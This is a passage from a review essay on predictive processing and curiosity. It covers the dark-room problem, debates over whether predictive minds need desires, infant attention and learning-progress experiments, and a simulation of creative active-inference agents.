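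Expected free energy easily accounts for the drinker's choice. Suppose he thinks he has a 0.8 chance of drinking too much if he takes a full wallet and a 0.2 chance if he takes a little cash. His preferences are 0.1 for drinking too much and 0.9 for not doing so, and he has nothing to learn either way. The full wallet scores −(0.8 ln 0.1 + 0.2 ln 0.9), which is about 1.86, and the cash scores about 0.54. The lower score is better, so he leaves the wallet at home. The calculation works because it uses one set of numbers for what he expects and another for what he would like, as the critics had asked.

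Sun and Firestone also object that Seth and colleagues never specify in *Curious Inferences* the period over which an agent reduces its errors. A day, a lifetime and the whole history of the species would give different results. They add that some activities have no apparent benefit for prediction over any period. A terminally ill patient may take a trip she has dreamed of for years, and people replay favourite songs and reread poems they already know.

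The patient is a weak counterexample, because evolution could have given people a curiosity that doesn't depend on how long they have left, just as it gave them an appetite that doesn't depend on a count of calories. The song is a better one, because someone who knows every note gains almost no information from hearing it again. We could still give the song a preference of 0.4 and silence a preference of 0.3, and the formula would then predict that she plays the song. But that prediction would come entirely from the preference, and we would have chosen the number because we had seen her play the song. A defender might suggest that some low level of the brain is still surprised by a chord that the listener knows is coming. That is possible, but Seth and colleagues do not argue for it.

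They had already conceded that their approach might not explain rollercoasters and poetry "in the details". They did not count this as a failure, because they regard the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, not a testable hypothesis. Sun and Firestone reply that reinforcement was not a testable hypothesis either, but people could and did test the claim that it accounts for everything we do. They also object to describing poetry and the like as rare, and quote Clark's remark that the need for personal growth raises the "most genuinely challenging" version of the problem.

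### Can a predictive mind have desires?

Clark had defended the single-state view in *Beyond desire?* (2019), arguing that desires are webs of prior beliefs and that one construct plays the role of both belief and desire. On this view, a person who wants a glass of water is predicting what they would sense while drinking it, and the precision of this prediction determines how strongly it moves them to act.

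In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Yon, Heyes and Press argue that one state cannot be both a belief and a desire at once. A brain that gives more precision, or weight, to a prediction must give less to the evidence against it. If the brain had to play down signals from a moving hand, people should have trouble following the hand's movement, yet they can correct a reach when something disturbs it halfway. Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, in which some people feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect not to enjoy. Different mechanisms seem to underlie the wanting and the expected pleasure. They accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they do not accept that this is true of every level.

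Junker and colleagues argue that both sides have overlooked a split within the theory. The optimistic version, which Van de Cruys and colleagues defend, contains only predictions of varying precision. The version with expected free energy also has preferred outcomes, which its models store separately from beliefs about how the world works. For example, an agent that prefers seeing red but has only ever encountered blue comes to expect blue everywhere, yet still prefers red. Junker and colleagues conclude that the agent has desires in the sense associated with David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

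Friston and his co-authors usually describe these preferences as beliefs about what the agent will do or encounter. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this mathematics means only a probability distribution. They argue that preferred outcomes function as desires because they guide the choice of action and don't change to fit the evidence. Others who use the formula seem comfortable describing preferences as utility or reward. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies it to household energy use, calls the preference term "expected utility", and *Active Inference with People* (2026) says the log preference can be treated as a reward.

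The theory could do without separate desires if agents learned their preferences the way they learn their beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss such a model by Noor Sajid and colleagues, in which an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. They imagine this agent ordering at random from the only restaurant in an Italian village. By chance it eats spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti, observes itself eating even more of it, and orders it for the rest of its life. In Sajid's simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than their goal learned to seek out the obstacles. People can also tell from a single bite that they dislike a food, without tracking how often they eat it.

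Junker and colleagues conclude that theorists must choose between a simple theory that leaves much of human action unexplained and a more complete one that includes something like desires. Their argument is about models and doesn't show how brains store preferences. But the red-and-blue case is hard to dismiss as a merely verbal dispute, because people do keep wanting things they have learned not to expect. Clark's best remaining option may be to explain the difference between wanting and expecting by how precision is set. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* develops an idea of this kind, in which feelings adjust precision and so make some possible actions more inviting than others. This account would still have to explain how feelings do this without being desires themselves.

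### Godfrey-Smith's restatement

Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the original objection in *Living on Earth* (2024) and concludes that there is more to life than reducing surprise. The psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh answers him in a 2026 review of *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. Much of the answer is familiar, but Lundh adds an example from Friston, who says that the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the light, because this resolves our uncertainty about what is there.

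The light switch shows that an agent can have a reason to act in a dark room, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to leave. If the room turns out to be bare, one look is enough to learn that. Lundh explains the rest by preferences, such as a human preference for light over darkness. He also questions the idea that preferences are beliefs. He doubts that bacteria have beliefs about what is likely to happen to them, and he holds that we cannot reduce prescriptions to descriptions. So although Lundh thinks the dark room "obviously" leaves the free-energy principle unharmed, his defence uses the distinction between preferences and beliefs that Klein and Junker's group say the theory needs. His defence works against Godfrey-Smith only if the theory may contain more than the reduction of surprise, which was Godfrey-Smith's point.

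### How much of this touches Clark's cultural answer?

Most of these objections concern how a prediction could move anyone to act, and Clark could accept them and keep his claim about culture. If Klein is right, Clark will have to add desires to his account. He could then say that art, science and games keep giving people new things to want, and his explanation of why humans seek so much novelty would change little.

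Culture has a definite role in the expected free energy account. The agent in the example went back to its room for good once it had seen the garden. If its neighbours kept rebuilding, so that it was again unsure what lay outside, the score for exploring would fall back to 0.511 each time and it would keep going out. Seth and colleagues explain why an agent investigates what it doesn't yet know, and Clark's designer environments explain why humans don't run out of things to investigate.

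The Homeostatic Room is a partial problem for Clark. Someone who grew up with music and friends has learned to give them high precision, and will miss them in the room. But a dog would presumably want to leave too, and human culture can't explain why.

The favourite song bears more directly on Clark's answer, because he argues that culture keeps people interested by moving the targets of prediction, and the target stays the same when someone returns to an old song. Clark might set the case aside because his paper is about novelty. But he also claims that, beyond our bodily needs, prediction-driven learning in these changing cultural environments determines the "shape and contents" of our mental lives, and old songs are a large part of many people's.

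Chomsky's dilemma is also a problem for the cultural answer, though a smaller one than for bare self-prediction. "She climbs because her culture taught her to give climbing high precision" would be empty if we knew about the teaching only from the climbing, but we can usually find out separately how someone grew up and who her friends were. Clark's explanation would be stronger if he said in advance which upbringings should produce climbers and which should produce people who stay at home.

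## Experiments with people and with artificial agents

Experimenters usually see their participants too briefly to compare upbringings, which would take years. But they can find out which activities hold someone's attention, and whether a simple rule about prediction error explains why. Infants are useful in these experiments because they have had little time to learn from their culture what is interesting.

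### What infants look at

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed animated boxes to 7- and 8-month-olds and used an eye tracker to record when they looked away. In the first experiment, 42 infants watched a box that opened repeatedly and sometimes had a toy inside. The chance of a toy varied between sequences. In the second, 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes in orders that ranged from monotonous to irregular.

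The researchers calculated the surprisal of each event for an ideal learner that starts with no expectation either way and counts what it sees. If a toy has appeared four times out of four, this learner gives a fifth toy a probability of 5/6, so a toy has a surprisal of 0.26 bits and an empty box has a surprisal of 2.58 bits.

Infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. In the first experiment they were least likely to look away when an event's surprisal was about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.42. Each increase of one standard deviation in squared surprisal (distance from the average in either direction) raised the chance of looking away by only 5 per cent in that experiment, and the result barely reached statistical significance. In the second experiment the increase was 31 or 43 per cent, depending on whether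 the ideal learner took account of which toy had come before.

These infants did not prefer the most predictable input, as the simplest dark-room agent would, nor did they simply like surprises. The curve doesn't show which rule they followed, because it could appear if they sought learning progress or if they found rare events tiring to process. Kidd and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves.

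### Robots that follow their own progress

Learning progress is the rate at which an agent's errors are falling. According to *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, researchers first proposed it as a practical way to make artificial agents learn efficiently, and only later as a hypothesis about the human brain.

Oudeyer and Smith describe a four-legged robot on an infant's play mat with a toy it could bite, a hanging toy it could bash and a second robot that imitated its sounds. The robot predicted the result of each action before trying it. It sorted its experiences into groups of similar situations, kept a separate record of its errors in each group, and usually chose an action from the group where it expected its errors to fall fastest. It began with aimless movements, went on to bite and bash the right toys, and later exchanged sounds with the other robot, although nobody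 had programmed this order.

Kiverstein and colleagues value such robots because they move from simple skills to complex ones without a teacher. Oudeyer calls the situations that attract these robots "progress niches". A robot's progress niches depend on its body as well as its knowledge.

Large prediction errors show that there is something a robot doesn't know, but a robot rewarded for the errors themselves can get stuck on errors that never go away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can listen to a tune or watch a dial that jumps at random between 0 and 1. Its best guess about the dial is always 0.5, and its average error stays at 0.25. Its error on the tune starts at 0.4 and falls with practice. If the robot seeks large errors, it listens to the tune until the error drops below 0.25, then watches the dial for ever. If it seeks learning progress, it gets no reward from the dial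 on average, so it stays with the tune until it has learned it.

Researchers still disagree about the exact formula for learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue from machine-learning results that a common version may work poorly, and propose ignoring the sign of the change in error. If someone rewrites the tune, for example, the robot's error jumps, so the common formula gives it a negative reward and drives it away just when there is something new to learn. With absolute values, the jump attracts it. But the dial's errors also rise and fall from moment to moment, so a robot using absolute values would have to average over many trials first, or the noise would trap it again.

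### Do adults follow progress or novelty?

People can fall into the same trap. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues showed 382 adults four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. The food followed simple rules in two families and a harder rule in the third. In the fourth it was random, so nobody could learn it. After practising with each family, participants chose freely which one to play for 250 trials. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as they could for a test, and the others to play whatever they wished.

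People preparing for a test spent 37 per cent of their trials on the random family, compared with 23 per cent for those who played freely. The test group presumably took a low score as a sign that they needed more practice. They still learned slightly more on average, because they also wasted less time on the easiest family.

To find out what guided each person, Ten and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices:

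attraction = a × (recent success rate) + b × (recent change in success rate)

The second term is learning progress. If someone's success rate on the third family has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, her learning progress there is 0.3, while on the random family it is about 0. If b is positive, the third family attracts her. If b is zero and a is negative, she prefers whatever she is worst at, so she ends up with the random family. The full formula fitted better than either term alone for more than 70 per cent of participants, whether or not they expected a test.

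Among people guided mainly by progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those guided mainly by their success rate. This fits the theory, but the researchers grouped people by the choices they had made rather than assigning them at random. Fast learners have more progress to follow, so some of the difference may reflect ability.

The monster game also can't cleanly separate learning progress from novelty, because a family's familiarity depended entirely on how often the person had chosen it. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) measured the two separately in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*. In their game, three characters hid behind a hedge, and 55 adults clicked where they thought each would reappear. One character's positions were widely scattered around a fairly stable spot.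 Another stayed close to its spot, but the spot kept moving. The third was in between. Participants received no reward for guessing correctly and could switch characters whenever they liked.

A computer model of an efficient learner estimated how fast errors were falling at each moment. People were more likely to stay with a character while their errors were falling, but novelty had no significant effect on staying. When they switched, both novelty and expected progress influenced which character they chose, with odds ratios of 2.39 and 1.27 respectively (1 would mean no effect). The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. People liked the most scattered character least, and their errors on it did not fall.

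This experiment is some of the best evidence that people seek novelty as well as progress, though novelty here means only that a person has seen one cartoon character less often than another. The researchers excluded four people who never switched characters, since they had done no exploring to analyse. That was reasonable, but it matters for the dark-room problem because it means the experiment describes how people explore, not how many of them do.

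Earlier evidence was less favourable to the idea that learning progress guides people's choices. Poli and colleagues discuss a 2014 experiment by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb in which people chose among 64 games and reported how much they were improving. These reports didn't predict their later choices, which depended on difficulty and novelty. Progress may guide people even though they are bad at reporting it, or it may matter in some tasks and not in others.

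### Does falling error feel good?

Kiverstein and colleagues set out to explain why people enjoy making progress, given that a robot can follow progress without enjoying it. They propose that bodily feelings track how fast prediction errors are falling compared with how fast the person expected them to fall. Someone who finds a conversation in a second language unexpectedly easy feels good, and someone who has to use crutches feels frustrated. On this view, even a large error can be pleasant if the person can resolve it and errors are falling overall.

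Miller, White and Scrivner (2024), in *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, apply the idea to horror films. They describe people as "slope-chasers", who look for situations in which prediction error falls steeply. A horror film builds tension and then resolves it, and viewers who have learned the clichés need films that break them, such as *The Blair Witch Project*. This account resembles Clark's account of how a tradition keeps changing what people have to predict, but adds a mechanism to explain the pleasure.

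The experiments with monsters and hedges support part of the proposal, because people tended to stay where their errors were falling. But those experiments mostly measured choices, while Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked about feelings directly. Their 75 participants bet on car races and rated their happiness every three or four trials. The size of each prize was random, so participants could not learn from it which car was faster.

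Happiness depended more on errors about the odds than on how much the prize exceeded expectations. That suits a theory linking pleasure to learning, but the direction of the error was crucial. If a person gives a car a 0.2 chance and it wins, the error is 0.8. The error is just as large if she gives it a 0.8 chance and it loses, but then she feels bad. The size of an error therefore can't determine how it feels. The model that fitted people's happiness used the odds they had learned, which counts against the possible reply that she was optimistically predicting a win in both cases. Participants were also happier when the odds were stable than when they kept changing (55.0 against 49.5), perhaps partly because they chose better. Miller and colleagues had instead suggested that people find pleasure in fairly volatile surroundings.

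*Mastering uncertainty*, a predictive-processing account of video games, predicts more specifically that players enjoy themselves when they reduce error faster than they expected, not simply when they do well. Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025), in *Leveling up fun*, tested this kind of claim with about 1.8 million player votes on levels of three video games. Players generally preferred levels of intermediate difficulty. For *Super Mario Maker*, the study also compared each level's advertised difficulty with the share of players who failed to finish it. Ratings were highest when the two matched, and lower when a level was easier than advertised.

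Brändle and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment in which 98 people guessed the numbers produced by a series of machines. People made the most guesses at machines whose numbers were about as scattered as those of the machines they had already met. The researchers conclude that people prefer to reduce error at the rate they expected rather than faster.

This is a problem for the falling-error proposal but does not refute it, because a level far easier than advertised may contain almost nothing to learn, and a player might finish it quickly without a long, satisfying fall in error. Nobody measured how fast individual players' errors fell in the commercial games, and in the guessing experiment the researchers measured how long people stayed, which is not the same as enjoyment. The results of a second experiment, with 44 people, are harder to explain by prediction error. Participants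 uncovered numbers on a grid and kept going longer when the numbers were high, even though they knew the points were worth nothing.

The preference for intermediate difficulty is also in doubt. In *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (2023), Cutting, Deterding and colleagues had 311 people play a board game against a computer that adjusted its play to lose by 15 points, draw or win by 15. The computer's target had no significant effect on how much people enjoyed the game or how long they played. Brändle and colleagues interpret a null result of this kind as support for the theory that learning progress is what people enjoy, because an opponent that keeps adjusting stops players from noticing their own improvement. But the experiment had no condition in which players could see themselves improve, so the result fits equally well with progress making no difference.

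The evidence that people pursue progress is fairly good, but the claim that they feel good when error falls faster than expected is much less secure.

### The enlightened room problem

None of these experiments tests Clark's claim that a changing environment is the main reason predictive agents seek novelty. Constant, Friston and Clark tried to test it by simulation in *Cultivating creativity* (2024). They start from what they call the enlightened room problem. A predictive agent can consider improbable possibilities, but only those its generative model allows. It can leave a dark room if its model favours leaving, but the problem is how it could find something its model does not contain. They answer that the environment can push it towards such things.

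An agent started at the centre of a grid of 100 by 100 squares, 250 of which held rewards. It had 100 moves to reach the edge and collect as many rewards as it could. Its model covered only its own square and the eight around it. It planned one move ahead, choosing by expected free energy. The agent preferred rewards to empty squares and had a strong preference against staying put. Its model did not represent the grid as a whole, so it contained no path across the grid.

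The researchers ran 100 agents in each of four conditions. In the first, nothing changed. In the second, the researchers altered the agents' beliefs every ten moves by giving small probabilities to results of actions that the agents had treated as impossible. In the third, they left the beliefs alone but redistributed the rewards on every move. In the fourth, they made both changes.

The researchers measured novelty as the entropy of an agent's moves. An agent that always moves in the same direction scores 0, and one that uses all nine options equally scores the maximum, log₂ 9 or 3.17 bits. They also recorded how much free energy varied during a run, as a rough measure of how surprising its progress was to the agent.

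| Condition | Mean rewards | Mean moves to reach the edge | Variety of movement (% of maximum) | Variance of free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2.98 | 50.01 | 0.05 | 0.0148 |
| Beliefs change | 2.88 | 75.75 | 50.17 | 0.0101 |
| Rewards move | 2.43 | 62.68 | 33.76 | 0.0219 |
| Both change | 2.18 | 57.95 | 66.58 | 0.0180 |

When only the rewards moved, the agents' behaviour became far more varied, but they collected fewer rewards and took longer to reach the edge. No condition was best on every measure. A few agents in the changing conditions collected many more rewards than any agent in the first condition. Only one of the 300 agents, agent 47, matched the first condition's average speed. Its rewards moved while its beliefs stayed fixed, and it reached the edge in 50 moves with three rewards and 20 per cent of the maximum variety. Constant and colleagues conclude that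 predictive agents can be creative, though imperfectly and with trade-offs.

The comparison with the first condition is weaker than it looks. Nearly all the agents in that condition walked in a single straight line, and 99 per cent of them collected the same number of rewards, which suggests they took the same walk across the same map. A straight walk of 50 squares would cross 1.25 rewards on average, so this walk was probably lucky, and the drop from 2.98 to 2.43 may mean little. The paper also reports that agents finished in under 63 moves only when the rewards alone were moving, apart from one agent in the second condition. This is hard to reconcile with a mean of 57.95 when both changed.

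A larger difficulty is that variety is a poor measure of creativity. An agent that chose at random among the nine moves would score close to the maximum. Constant and colleagues reply that artists such as Jean Arp and Max Ernst used chance in their work, and that a product can be both new and apt however it came about. That is fair, but the more varied agents collected fewer rewards on average, so most of the new paths were not especially apt.

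The results also support Clark's argument less than he might have hoped. Disturbing the agents' beliefs produced more variety than moving the rewards did, although Clark mainly emphasises the role of the environment. The researchers had also switched off the agents' learning, whereas Clark's musicians and mathematicians get better at something and then meet a harder version of it. Rewards that move at random do not provide that progression.

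Above all, the agents did not build their own changing world, whereas people do on Clark's account. The researchers moved the rewards, and no agent affected what another encountered. A closer test would let agents learn, leave marks on the grid and pass the marked grid on to other agents. Researchers could then see whether the agents keep finding new things to predict in their world or settle into arranging tiles.
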